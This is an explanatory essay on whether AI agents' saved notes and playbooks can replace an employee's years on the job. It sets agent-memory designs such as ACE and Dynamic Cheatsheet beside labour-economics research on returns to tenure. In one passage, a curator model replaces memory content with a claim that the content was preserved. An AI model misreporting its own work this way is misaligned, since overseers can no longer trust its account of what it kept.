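# Can an AI agent's written memory replace an employee's years on the job?

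## Why agents start each task without experience, and the case for giving them notes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might search a database, read the results, fill in a form and send it. A run is one task carried out from a fresh start to its end. Most agents keep nothing from one run to the next. After processing a thousand invoices, such an agent starts the next one with no more information than it had before the first, whereas a clerk who had processed as many would know which suppliers forget the tax number and which manager has to sign above a certain sum. Many developers therefore have their agents write notes after a task, in files that later runs read. They hope this written memory can do for an agent what years in the same job do for a person.

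### Where the experience goes

A language model is a function from text to text. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, and in ordinary use nobody changes them afterwards. The trained model underneath an agent is its base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this function as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. The function stores nothing from the previous call. Chatbots can refer back to what a user typed five minutes ago because the surrounding software adds the earlier conversation to each new prompt, out of the user's sight.

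A model's context is the text it can see at a given moment. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines it as the tokens (word fragments) included when someone samples from the model. Context has a maximum length. During a run it fills up with instructions, tool results and the model's own reasoning, all of which are lost when the run ends. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes the same loss when the context fills up before the work is finished. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that open files, half-made plans and working hypotheses also disappear when a process is interrupted, which is why some coding agents save their drafts and terminal state outside the prompt.

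The harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and loads its files, controls what enters the context. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), harnesses encode assumptions about what the company's model Claude cannot do on its own, and those assumptions go out of date as models improve. A model cannot remember past tasks on its own, so the harness has to provide that memory.

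Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, give a formula that shows where memory fits. In slightly simplified notation:

aₜ ∼ π(aₜ | θ, I, oₜ, mₜ)

At step t, the agent draws its action aₜ from a probability distribution π. This distribution depends on the weights θ, a standing instruction I, the current observation oₜ, and mₜ, which is whatever the harness has fetched from the memory store (the files or database that survive between runs). If the store is empty, the first step of the thousandth run on a task has the same inputs as the first step of the first run. The agent may choose a different action because sampling is random, but the probability of each action is the same.

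Developers could make an agent learn from experience by updating its model's weights, θ, after every task. *Memento-Skills* (2026) observes that the cost and complexity of continual updates lead most developers to use frozen models instead, and that a model with fixed weights can adapt only through its input. Anything an agent learns on the job must therefore be given back to it as text.

*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* explains that pasting the full record of every run (its trajectory) into the next prompt fails because the logs eventually exceed the context window. Well before then, processing them takes a lot of computation, because the work of relating each token to the others grows with the square of the prompt's length. So developers store something shorter. A lesson is a short statement, drawn from one or more trajectories, of what to do or avoid next time. A playbook is an organised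 collection of lessons.

### A receipt in the wrong format

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe a case from an IBM platform on which companies build assistants for office work. A user asked an expense-claim assistant to submit a claim for employee E-1042 for a $42.75 meal at the Northstar Cafe on 14 July 2026. The receipt was a photograph in HEIC format, which the claims procedure did not support. The assistant tried to submit the claim before converting the file, and it called the submission tool twice in total. The run took 13 steps and 18.53 seconds.

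IBM's memory software then drew a guideline from the trajectory, that the assistant should convert unsupported receipts before submitting them. When a claim later came in for a different employee with a TIFF receipt, the harness retrieved the guideline. This time the assistant converted the receipt to PDF first and called the submission tool only once. It finished in 10 steps and 11.35 seconds, about 39% less time than before.

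The second call to the submission tool could matter much more than the seven seconds, since Jayaram and colleagues note that a repeated call in finance or insurance can create a duplicate claim or payment. The wording of the guideline mattered too. A note that said "convert HEIC files" would have been accurate but might not have helped with a TIFF.

Jayaram and colleagues present the case as a single qualitative example. Because the two claims had different inputs, they treat the step counts and times as descriptive and don't use them to make a controlled estimate of improvement. A test of whether memory helped would run the same agent on the same TIFF claim with an empty memory store, since it might have converted the file anyway. The traces do show the agent correctly applying a procedure from one employee's claim to another's, with no change to the base model in between.

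### Memory, and what people confuse it with

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) defines agent memory narrowly, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. The term covers the knowledge that Claude gets from experience, meaning its dealings with users, its assigned tasks and whatever it retains between sessions. It excludes changes to the model's weights, learning within a single conversation, and compaction, which is the summarising of a long conversation so that it can continue.

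Training would mean collecting many examples of awkward receipts and adjusting the weights until the model converted them without a reminder. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, sort every technique for altering an agent's output by whether it changes the model's lasting internal state or its context. To tell which, they withhold the text. Without IBM's guideline, the assistant would behave as it did before the first claim, while a trained model would go on converting receipts. Xu and colleagues mean this partly as an argument for training, but they also say that external notes were the right choice for products, because people can inspect a note, reverse it and deploy it safely. Nobody can yet do the same reliably for continual changes to weights.

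During the first claim, the assistant learned within a single conversation, which is usually called in-context learning. It tried to submit, then converted the file, and the right order of steps stayed in its context until the run ended. IBM's software then extracted a guideline, and memory in the narrow sense begins with that extraction. Without it, the knowledge would have been lost with the rest of the context.

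Compaction is the easiest of these to mistake for memory because it also involves the model writing notes to itself. When a run outgrows the context window, the model summarises the earlier turns and continues from the summary, which is useful only until the task ends. Anthropic similarly distinguishes memory from context editing, another way to save space. For a coding agent, context editing clears old file contents and test results from a long run, while memory files preserve what the agent learned about bugs and its design decisions.

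Researchers use the term more loosely. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025, with a steep rise in 2025, and counts weights as "internal" memory alongside external stores. It also separates memory that serves a user, such as a traveller's preference for trains, from memory of the agent's own experience. An agent might learn by doing the work, for example, that a claims system cannot take certain files. This second kind is closer to what an employee picks up on the job, though the line is not perfectly clean, since a good assistant with twenty years' experience knows the boss's preferences as well as the filing system.

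### Early systems

The idea of giving agents written experience goes back to 2023, and the systems of that time are now mainly of historical interest. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent attempt a task, receive a signal of success or failure, write a short reflection on what went wrong, and try again with the reflection in its context. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text game, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials. However, it was always retrying the same task, which is closer to resitting an exam than to gaining experience in a job, and in these tests it kept only its last three reflections. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) set out to create believable characters, not to improve anyone's work. They filled a simulated town with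 25 agents, each with a record of its experiences. The software retrieved entries by recency, importance and relevance, and the model periodically drew broader conclusions from them and added those to the record. When one agent wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, others passed on the invitations and turned up. Common faults included failing to retrieve the relevant memory and embellishing memories that were retrieved. ExpeL (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) was closer to present practice. As Jayaram and colleagues describe it, the system drew insights from a set of training tasks and applied them to other tasks, and the model could vote an insight up or down, with deletion once its score reached zero.

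Luo and colleagues see the field as progressing from storing trajectories to reflecting on single ones, and then to abstracting rules from many. They call the last stage "experience", which suggests a comparison with human workers that the engineering alone does not establish.

### The argument for substitution

Tenure is the time a worker has spent with their present employer. 机器之心 compares it to an agent's accumulated sessions in its account of an Anthropic experiment, in which Claude built a set of linked reference pages. According to that account, Claude's knowledge was like a new employee's at first and came to resemble a veteran's over many sessions. Claude built the pages from about 350,000 files belonging to Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. The comparison needs an argument to support it, because a newcomer who read the whole company archive would know a great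 deal, but few people would call that years on the job.

The conclusion of that argument is that written memory can stand in for years on the job, so an agent with a good store of lessons can start a task with the advantage that a long-serving employee has over a new one. The argument rests on six premises.

1. What makes a long-serving worker better is mostly knowledge of the job and the firm. If the advantage came largely from something else, such as the trust of colleagues, or the fact that people who were bad at the job had already left, a notebook could not supply it.

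2. An agent's own records contain that knowledge, and someone or something can put it into text. Luo and colleagues define a trajectory as the sequence of observations and actions within a session, so whatever the agent never observed is missing from it. The E-1042 trajectory could show that a HEIC receipt caused trouble. It would not show why the finance department had never added support for the format. There is also a problem of selection, since, as Anthropic puts it, Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

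3. Later runs do better for reading it. The measure is the no-memory baseline, and the gain has to justify the extra text that the model must process.

4. The lessons are right, or someone finds the errors. An agent that misreads the cause of a failure will write the misreading down. 机器之心 notes that later sessions may then read the mistaken note and trust it.

5. The lessons stay valid as the firm and the model change. A lesson that was true when written and no longer is true is a stale lesson. If the claims system began to accept TIFF files, the assistant would go on converting them, and no error message would appear. Luo and colleagues remark that outdated knowledge often fails in this quiet way, because it still looks relevant to the task. A new base model raises a different difficulty, since a lesson written to correct one model's habits may be useless to another.

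6. Reading a lesson is close enough to having learned it. Xu and colleagues compare agent memory to a diary. A person who has written a lesson in a diary benefits only by consulting it, and only when the situation is similar enough to prompt them to look. A person who has absorbed the lesson has it everywhere.

The second and third premises are enough to support the modest conclusion that notes are useful, as the expense claim illustrates. Someone could accept that and still reject the idea that notes can replace tenure. The first premise connects notes to tenure in particular. Without it, notes might still raise an agent's output, but they would replace something smaller than tenure, perhaps a good induction manual. The fourth and fifth premises are about time. A benchmark that lasts an afternoon can satisfy both, because the tasks stay the same and the store has no time to fill with mistakes,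 whereas an employee's tenure runs through reorganisations and new software. Short trials are therefore weaker evidence for these two premises than for the third.

People are most likely to misunderstand each other over the sixth. Xu and colleagues are correct that an agent which only adds to its notes has the same weights on its last run as on its first. They also grant that a frozen model can apply an abstract rule when the rule is in its context, and that the model and notes together may improve substantially. An employer pays for the work of the whole system and may not care which part makes it competent. But the employer would notice if the harness failed to retrieve the right lesson from the notes because the new task looked nothing like the old one.

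## What workers gain from years with one employer

The argument that notes can replace tenure starts from the premise that long-serving workers are better mostly because they know the job and the firm. Labour economists have studied a similar idea since the 1960s, mostly through wages, because employers keep exact records of what they pay each person and much vaguer ones of what each person gets done.

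Economists take their vocabulary for this from Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964), which treated skill as an investment. General human capital is skill that raises a worker's output at many employers, while firm-specific human capital raises it at only one. A clerk's ability to reconcile accounts is general, but knowing which manager has to sign above a certain sum is firm-specific and has no value once the clerk leaves. In Becker's model, the firm and the worker both invest in firm-specific skill and share the gains, so wages should rise the longer someone stays, though by less than output does. The wage increase caused by time with one employer is called the return to tenure. Economists distinguish it from the return to experience, which the worker could have earned anywhere.

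### The wage equation

Topel (1990), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, sets out the problem with an equation for the wage w of worker i at employer j in year t. With small changes of notation it is:

ln wᵢⱼₜ = β₁Xᵢₜ + β₂Tᵢⱼₜ + μᵢ + φᵢⱼ + νᵢⱼₜ

X is the worker's total years in the labour market, and β₁ is the return to that experience. T is tenure, and β₂ is the return to tenure. The worker effect μ covers whatever would make the worker well paid at any firm, such as ability. The match effect φ covers how well the worker and this employer suit each other. The term ν is noise, including mistakes in the survey. Economists use the logarithm of the wage because a change of 0.01 in the logarithm, called a log point, is close to a 1% change in the wage.

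A survey can record wages, experience and tenure, but nobody observes μ or φ. Suppose that, among workers with the same experience, each extra year of tenure goes with an increase of b in μ + φ. An ordinary regression then gives β₂ + b instead of β₂. We can expect b to be positive, because able people seem to change jobs less often and people whose jobs suit them have little reason to leave.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. A thousand people start work on the same day. Half the jobs pay £22 an hour and half pay £18, and nobody gets a rise. Ten years later, 80% of the people in the better-paid jobs are still there, but only 20% of those in the worse-paid ones. The original thousand earned £20 an hour on average, and those who stayed earn £21.20. Anyone comparing the two groups would find a 6% return to tenure, even though nobody's pay rose.

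The example leaves out where the leavers went, which Topel thinks matters a great deal. People usually leave for something better, and then they appear in the survey as newcomers on good wages. In his simplest case, workers receive random job offers and take any that beats their present wage. If tenure has no effect on pay, a worker's wage is just the best offer they have had. That depends on how many offers they have had, and so on experience, but not on when the best one came, so b is zero among people with equal experience. If wages do rise with tenure, an outside offer has to make up for what the worker would lose by leaving, so the people who move are those with unusually good new matches. They raise the average wage of newcomers, which makes b negative, and the ordinary regression then gives too low a figure for the effect of tenure. Most economists in this field still expect the upward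 bias to be larger, though theory alone cannot establish that.

### Different answers from one American survey

The best-known estimates all come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American households since 1968.

Altonji and Shakotko (1987) tried to isolate variation in tenure that is unrelated to the quality of the worker or the match. If a survey recorded a man in the same job at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 years of tenure, his average tenure is 5 and his deviations from it are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. These deviations sum to zero in every job, so they cannot be correlated with anything that stays fixed throughout the job. Altonji and Shakotko assumed that μ and φ stay fixed, and used only these deviations to estimate β₂. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026) report in *Returns to Tenure*, a review of 47 published studies, that an ordinary regression on the same data gave a ten-year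 return of 30%, while the new method gave 2.7%. The preferred estimate was 6.6%, which corrects for people finding better matches as their careers go on.

Abraham and Farber (1986), in *Job Duration, Seniority, and Earnings*, reached a similar result by a different method. They added each job's eventual length to the regression, reasoning that a job that lasts twenty years was probably a good match from the start. This removed most of the apparent return to seniority. For blue-collar men outside unions, the return fell from 1.42% to 0.24% a year, according to Theodoropoulos and Singleton. A drawback of this method is that how long a job lasts depends partly on how its wage developed.

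Topel used the same survey and found a large return to tenure. He began with year-to-year wage growth within the same job. Subtracting last year's wage from this year's removes μ and φ and leaves β₁ + β₂, because experience and tenure both rise by one year. He put this sum at 12.6% a year for men just entering the labour market. To split it, he compared men who had started their current jobs at different points in their careers, which gave a return to experience of 7.1%. That left about 5.5% for the first year of tenure. The yearly gain shrinks as tenure grows, and the total over ten years was 25 log points, or 28%.

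Topel argued that the true return was probably even higher. A man who starts a job late in his career has had longer to find a good match, so the 7.1% includes some of the gains from changing jobs, and Topel had subtracted too much. He also looked at 4,367 men who had lost a job through a layoff or plant closing and had since found another. Those who had spent up to five years in the old job were earning about 9% less a week than before. The loss was about 20% for men who had spent six to ten years there, 25% for eleven to twenty years, and 36% for more than twenty. Losing firm-specific skills would produce this pattern, though Topel concedes that long jobs may have paid better all along.

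Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, re-examined both sets of results and traced Topel's higher figure to three causes: his wage and tenure data referred to different years, he used another survey to remove the general trend in wages, and his estimator differed from that of Altonji and Shakotko. Their own estimate was 11 log points over ten years, which they thought was probably still too high because of the wage measure all the studies used. Altonji was reassessing his own work, so he was not neutral, but the data problems are specific and others could check them.

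Estimates from newer data still differ by method. Theodoropoulos and Singleton applied the rival methods to the same British payroll records, covering 154,199 pairings of a full-time worker with a private employer between 2005 and 2020. The ordinary regression gave a return to ten years of tenure of 16.5 log points, while the Altonji and Shakotko method gave 6.6. A third method, which allowed each pairing its own fixed wage level and separated experience from tenure much as Topel had, gave 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

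Estimates of the return to tenure can also be too low, a bias economists have taken seriously only recently. When a firm has a good year, it often raises pay and hires at the same time, so many of its workers are new when wages are high, and tenure looks less valuable than it is. Snell, Martins and colleagues (2018) compared workers only with others in the same firm in the same year. Theodoropoulos and Singleton report that this raised estimates by 20 to 40% relative to the usual methods. The estimated return to ten years of tenure was about 12% in the largest German firms and 9% in the largest Portuguese ones. Theodoropoulos and Singleton conclude that there is no single return to tenure, and that each estimate is specific to a labour market and method. Studies find a modest positive return too often to dismiss it, but its size is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

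### Skill that leaves with the worker

A worker's time at a firm is also time in an industry and an occupation, and the equation above has no term for either. Derek Neal (1995) separated them by following workers who had lost their jobs. According to Theodoropoulos and Singleton's summary, those who found work in the same industry kept a large part of the return to their previous tenure, while those who changed industry lost much more. If the old job had taught them only skills useful at the old firm, it should not have mattered where they went next.

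When Daniel Parent added total years in the industry to the wage equation in *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* (2000), the return to seniority almost vanished, although this varied by occupation. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) controlled for detailed occupation as well as industry, and Theodoropoulos and Singleton report their estimate of the remaining return to tenure as less than half a per cent after eight years. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) used German data and described occupations by their tasks. They found that workers tend to move between occupations with similar tasks and carry skills across, so even an occupation may be too narrow a category for what people learn.

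Large organisations may be an exception. In an Australian study by Dobbie, MacMillan and Watson (2014), also in the review, the ten-year return to tenure was only 1.5% and disappeared once the economists controlled for time in the occupation. In firms with more than 500 employees, a return of 4.2% remained after the same control. A big firm plausibly has more forms, systems and unwritten rules to learn, but it is also more likely to have a pay scale that rewards people for long service regardless of what they have learned.

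None of this contradicts the premise as a claim about knowledge, because the premise covers the job as well as the firm. But it does change which newcomer a veteran should be compared with. A veteran clerk knows far more than a school-leaver, but perhaps only a little more than a clerk with ten years at a competitor. A language model trained on a lot of writing about accounts is arguably closer to the clerk from the competitor. If so, tenure would fill the smaller of the two gaps.

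### Why pay can rise when output does not

Theories in which long-serving workers earn more without having learned anything pose a bigger threat to the premise. Edward Lazear proposed one in 1979. Suppose a worker produces £100 worth of goods a day for an entire career. The firm could pay £100 a day throughout, or it could start at £80 and finish at £120. Total pay is about the same, but under the second scheme a worker caught slacking early on could lose the higher pay later, which gives them a reason to make an effort from the first day. An economist who looked only at the wages would see a 50% return to tenure.

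In Boyan Jovanovic's model, also from 1979, neither the worker nor the firm knows at the start how well the worker fits the job, and both learn this over time. Poor matches end, and the firm pays the workers who remain according to how well they fit. Their average wage therefore rises with tenure, although nobody has become better at the work. *Labor Mobility and Wages*, by Mincer and Jovanovic, combines this with skill. People differ in how well they suit a particular firm and in how much they learn there, and both affect how long they stay and what they earn. The two explanations can both be true, which is part of why they are difficult to separate.

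Long-serving employees may also benefit from their reputation. In *Employer Learning, Productivity and the Earnings Distribution*, Kahn and Lange (2011) start by observing that wages spread out as workers gain experience. This could happen because employers gradually learn how productive each worker already was, or because workers' productivity changes by different amounts. A firm that gives a ten-year employee its largest accounts may be responding to either. In the first case, the employee's advantage is a record that has given others reason to trust them.

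The practical importance of deferred pay is uncertain. Abraham and Farber took the small return to tenure that remained in their data as evidence that deferred pay mattered less than economists had believed. Wages can also fail to reflect what workers learn, because a firm has little reason to pay more for knowledge that no competitor would pay for. Adda and Dustmann (2023), whom Theodoropoulos and Singleton cite on this point, stress that a low return to tenure does not show that workers lack firm-specific skills. It therefore makes sense to look at the few workplaces where someone measured output directly.

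### Measuring the work itself

*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) uses monthly records from Safelite, then the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States. A typical installer drove to the customer and fitted the glass alone, averaging about three windscreens a day. The records cover January 1994 to July 1995 and follow 1,225 new hires from their first month on the job. Shaw and Lazear could therefore compare each installer with the same installer some months earlier, which removes μ and φ from the comparison.

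Installers' output was 53% higher after a year than at the start, which is the clearest evidence in this literature that people get much better at a job by doing it. The pay of installers on hourly wages did not rise over that year, so a wage regression would have shown no learning.

Some of the increase may come from greater effort. Safelite was moving its installers from hourly pay to piece rates (payment for each windscreen), and hourly workers' output rose 18% when they switched, presumably because they tried harder with the skill they already had. Shaw and Lazear also could not separate firm-specific skill from trade skill, because they had data from only one company. Fitting a windscreen is much the same anywhere, and installers did move between companies.

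Shaw and Lazear found that the early output curve was more than 50% steeper when they compared workers with each other than when they compared each worker with their own past. The difference came from weak installers leaving. Under hourly pay, installers who left within six months had started out fitting 37% fewer windscreens than those who stayed, while earning only 6% less. The longer-serving installers were better, but experience accounted for only part of their advantage.

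In the full sample, which included long-serving installers, output peaked in the second year and then fell, from 2.9 windscreens a day to 2 on piece rates and from 2.2 to 1.6 on hourly pay. Hourly wages kept rising. Shaw and Lazear doubt that skill decays so quickly and suspect that boredom is the cause. They point out that the job is simple. More complex work should have a longer learning curve.

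Cardiac surgery offers a rare way to separate a worker's general skill from the effect of the workplace, because some surgeons operate at several hospitals in the same year. They take their general skill to each hospital but usually work with a different team of anaesthetists, nurses and technicians. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in an abstract reproduced by Healthcare Economist (2009), found that a surgeon's performance at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations they had recently done there, while operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. If the improvement had come from general skill, operations at other hospitals should have helped too.

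Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that the cause is familiarity with the hospital's assets. That could mean knowing the equipment, the procedures or the people, which are quite different kinds of knowledge. The study also measures recent practice at a hospital, not years of service, so a surgeon with twenty years at a hospital but few recent cases there would count as having little experience there.

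Research on nurses gives more direct evidence about teams. Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014) studied a large American hospital system and found that patients did better when their nurses had worked longer on that particular ward. When experienced nurses left, the ward's performance fell by more than the loss of their individual skill could explain, so part of their contribution was apparently to how the group worked together.

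These are single occupations. To get a picture of a whole economy, Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, surveyed managers and owners at 2,747 Danish firms, chosen to represent private employers with at least five staff. They asked each respondent to imagine hiring someone aged 35 or over, with no relevant experience, into the firm's most common occupation, and to estimate how many years would pass before extra time at the firm stopped making that person noticeably more productive.

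Learning lasted one year in 48.5% of jobs, two years in 13.9%, three or four in 27.4%, and five or more in about 10%. The average was 2.2 years, ranging from 1.5 for unskilled manual work to 2.9 for jobs that require a high level of knowledge.

Caplin and colleagues then asked about hires who had done similar work elsewhere:

| Relevant experience elsewhere | All jobs | Jobs a novice learns in 1 year | Jobs a novice learns in 5 years or more |
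|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 3–4 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 years or more | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Across all jobs, a decade of outside experience cuts learning time by about two-thirds. The remaining eight months or so are the closest thing in this literature to a direct measure of what a competent outsider still has to learn. In the jobs that take longest to learn, more than a year remains.

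The figures are managers' opinions about imaginary employees. They cover only each firm's most common job, so they include few senior specialists. Caplin and colleagues also assumed that everyone reaches the same maximum, however much experience they brought. Still, the managers' answers about starting pay agreed well with the Danish government's records, which gives some reason to believe their other answers. By combining the answers with a model of long-term employment, Caplin and colleagues estimated that productivity grows with tenure two to three times as much as wages do. A Belgian study by Gagliardi, Grinza and Rycx (2023), described by Theodoropoulos and Singleton, also found that firms produce more when their workers have longer tenure, though the gains shrink as tenure lengthens.

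### The components of tenure

The premise holds up fairly well for the first few years in a job, when people improve a great deal, mostly through learning of some kind. It is weaker for later years, when pay often keeps rising for other reasons. It is weaker still at explaining why a firm's veterans outperform its recent hires, because the recent hires include people who will not last. The windscreen records show the effect of practice and the hospital studies show the effect of familiarity, but none of this research measured the other kinds of knowledge (facts, procedures and relationships) separately, so the ratings for those three are rougher than the others.

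| Component | In the case of a clerk | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the firm | Knows which supplier forgets the tax number | Caplin and colleagues: experienced outsiders still need about eight months | Moderate for firm-specific knowledge as a whole; no separate estimate for facts |
| Procedures | Knows the order of steps in a claim | Same survey; Huckman and Pisano's results on familiarity with a hospital fit this too | Moderate, and also not separate |
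| Practised skill | Reconciles accounts quickly and without slips | Shaw and Lazear: 53% more output after a year. Neal and Parent: much of the wage return follows the industry | Strong, but much of the skill is portable |
| Relationships | Knows whom to ring, and they answer | Bartel and colleagues on nurses; possibly Huckman and Pisano on surgeons | Moderate in hospital teams, thin elsewhere |
| A record that earns trust | Gets the large accounts without supervision | Kahn and Lange set out the mechanism, which is hard to tell apart from real improvement | Weak |
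| Selection of good matches | Is still there because the job suited them | Abraham and Farber; British estimates that fall towards zero; weak installers leaving Safelite | Strong that it happens; Topel disputes its effect on wage estimates |
| Incentives | Works hard to keep a well-paid post | Hourly pay at Safelite rose while output fell; Abraham and Farber found a smaller role for deferred pay | Mixed |

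## How an agent turns finished tasks into a playbook

Notes can replace a clerk's knowledge of the job only if a person or a program can extract that knowledge from the records of an agent's runs. Usually a language model does this, often the same one that did the task. In each cycle, the harness records the run, a model or a test judges the outcome, a model extracts lessons, and the lessons go into the memory store. When the next task arrives, the harness selects some of the stored text and places it in the context.

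Three designs from 2025 differ mainly in how they maintain their written memory and what they take from it. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) has a model rewrite a single document after every task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate lessons and retrieves only those from the most similar earlier task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds small numbered entries to a playbook and leaves the existing text alone.

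### From a finished run to a lesson

ACE's instructions to its models include an example from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. An agent has to work out how much money its user has sent to roommates since 1 January. It searches the user's payments for descriptions such as "rent" and "utilities" and gets a total of 79, but the correct total is 1,068. The agent never checks the contacts on the user's phone, which show who the roommates are.

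The trajectory of this run contains the agent's code, its reasoning and the results, so a model that reads it has a fair chance of finding the mistake. Some records contain less, because web pages are so long that Ouyang and colleagues use the agent's reasoning in place of the pages it saw. If the agent misread a page, the record contains the misreading but not the page's text.

Judging the outcome is harder. AppWorld has tests that contain the right total, so the agent's failure is plain, but most offices have no such tests. In another of ACE's examples, the agent has to collect all of a user's playlists but stops after a fixed number of pages and finds 10 out of 23. The code runs without an error message, so only the test shows the mistake. Without it, an agent might save the faulty code as a method that works.

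Instead of tests, ReasoningBank uses the agent's own base model to judge whether a task succeeded. On online shopping tasks, the model's judgments were right 72.7% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy, the agent did about equally well with any judge that was 70% to 90% accurate, and best with a perfect one. A plausible reason is that a lesson can be sound even when the judgment behind it is wrong. But on a financial labelling task, ACE's playbook made the agent slightly worse when the agent learned during the test with no correct answers to check against.

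ReasoningBank next has the model extract lessons from the run by explaining why the approach worked or, after a failure, what caused it and how to prevent it. The model may write up to three lessons per run, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and body text. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the share of shopping tasks the agent completed from 46.5% to 49.7%.

A single run cannot show which of the agent's choices made the difference, so Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent attempt each task five times and draw lessons from comparing the attempts. This raised the success rate of a single attempt from 49.7% to 53.0%. Employees rarely get this evidence because they aren't asked to repeat the same job five times.

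The designs differ in how specific a lesson should be. Ouyang and colleagues tell the model to write lessons that apply beyond a particular website or request. This makes the lessons easier to transfer, but it also filters out much of what economists would call firm-specific knowledge. The model would record "Check that the supplier's details are complete" but not the name of the supplier who always forgets the tax number. Zhang and colleagues instead ask for details, such as the exact format in which a particular app returns its data. An agent that is supposed to replace a veteran of one firm needs such specific lessons at least as much as general ones.

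### Merging lessons into the store

Two equations describe the basic version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. For the i-th question xᵢ and the current memory Mᵢ:

ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

The same model works as both generator and curator, under different instructions. As the generator, it answers a question with the memory in its prompt. As the curator, it reads the old memory, the question and the answer, judges for itself whether the answer is right, and rewrites the whole memory. A second version of the method first retrieves the three most similar earlier questions with their answers, uses them to rewrite the memory, and then answers the new question.

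Suzgun and colleagues got their most striking result on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the second version. Early on, it had written a Python program that tries every combination, and the curator saved the program. With similar instructions but an empty memory, GPT-4o solved 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet only went from 12% to 14%, because it kept doing the arithmetic itself and never had a program to save. Both models are long out of date, but no agent can save a method it never finds. The puzzle is also unusually favourable to memory, because one method solves every case.

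Rewriting the whole document lets the curator correct, combine or delete anything in it, but the curator also has to reproduce everything that should stay. Suzgun and colleagues sometimes saw a model replace the previous content with a remark that it had been preserved, so the next run would receive only the remark.

Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. They call this context collapse. The agent scored 63.7% without any memory, so losing the notes should account for only part of the drop. Perhaps the remaining 122 tokens were misleading, the extra instructions in Dynamic Cheatsheet's prompt did not suit the task, or the rest of the drop was chance. This is only one case,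 and Zhang and colleagues developed a rival method, but the truncated updates that Suzgun and colleagues found in their own system make it plausible.

A related problem, brevity bias, prevents a detailed playbook from developing, rather than destroying it in one step as context collapse does. Systems that revise a prompt over many rounds tend to drift gradually towards short, general instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues on generating software tests, in which the revisions kept producing nearly the same instruction. It said to write tests that ensure the code behaves as expected, which any programmer would already know to do.

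ACE avoids full rewrites by splitting the work among three roles. The generator does the task. The reflector studies the trajectory and any test results, diagnoses what went wrong, and tags existing entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. The curator proposes only what the playbook lacks. Ordinary code then inserts the new entries, with no language model involved. In pseudocode, one update looks like this:

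```
UPDATE(playbook, task):
    trajectory = GENERATOR(task, playbook)
    feedback   = test results or error messages from the run

    # up to 5 rounds of reflection
    reflection, tags = REFLECTOR(trajectory, feedback, playbook)

    for each (id, tag) in tags:
        if tag is "helpful":  playbook[id].helpful += 1
        if tag is "harmful":  playbook[id].harmful += 1

    additions = CURATOR(task, trajectory, reflection, playbook)
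    for each (section, text) in additions:
        add (new id, helpful=0, harmful=0, text) to section

    if deduplication is due:
        merge entries that have nearly the same meaning
    return playbook
```

Suppose that the playbook already had an entry about payments when the agent failed the roommate task. Before the update, it might read:

```
[shr-00011] helpful=3 harmful=0 :: To classify payments, search
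their descriptions for keywords.
```

After the update:

```
[shr-00011] helpful=3 harmful=1 :: To classify payments, search
their descriptions for keywords.

[shr-00012] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: To find out who the roommates
are, use the Phone app's contacts. Do not guess from payments.
```

The new lesson follows an example from Zhang and colleagues, while the older entry, the identifiers and the counts are illustrative. The older entry keeps its wording but gets a mark against it. Under the published instructions, the curator can only add entries, so it can place a correction next to bad advice but cannot remove the advice. Removing it depends on the counters and later pruning.

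In return, the model never has to reproduce old entries, so it can't lose them by summarising. On AppWorld's normal tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent scored 53.3 on average without a playbook, 56.9 when ACE rewrote its playbook in full, and 70.3 when ACE made small additions. Most of the gain therefore depended on how ACE added lessons to the playbook. Small additions also save time and money. On the financial labelling task, ACE took about an hour and a half and cost $2.90 to process everything, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

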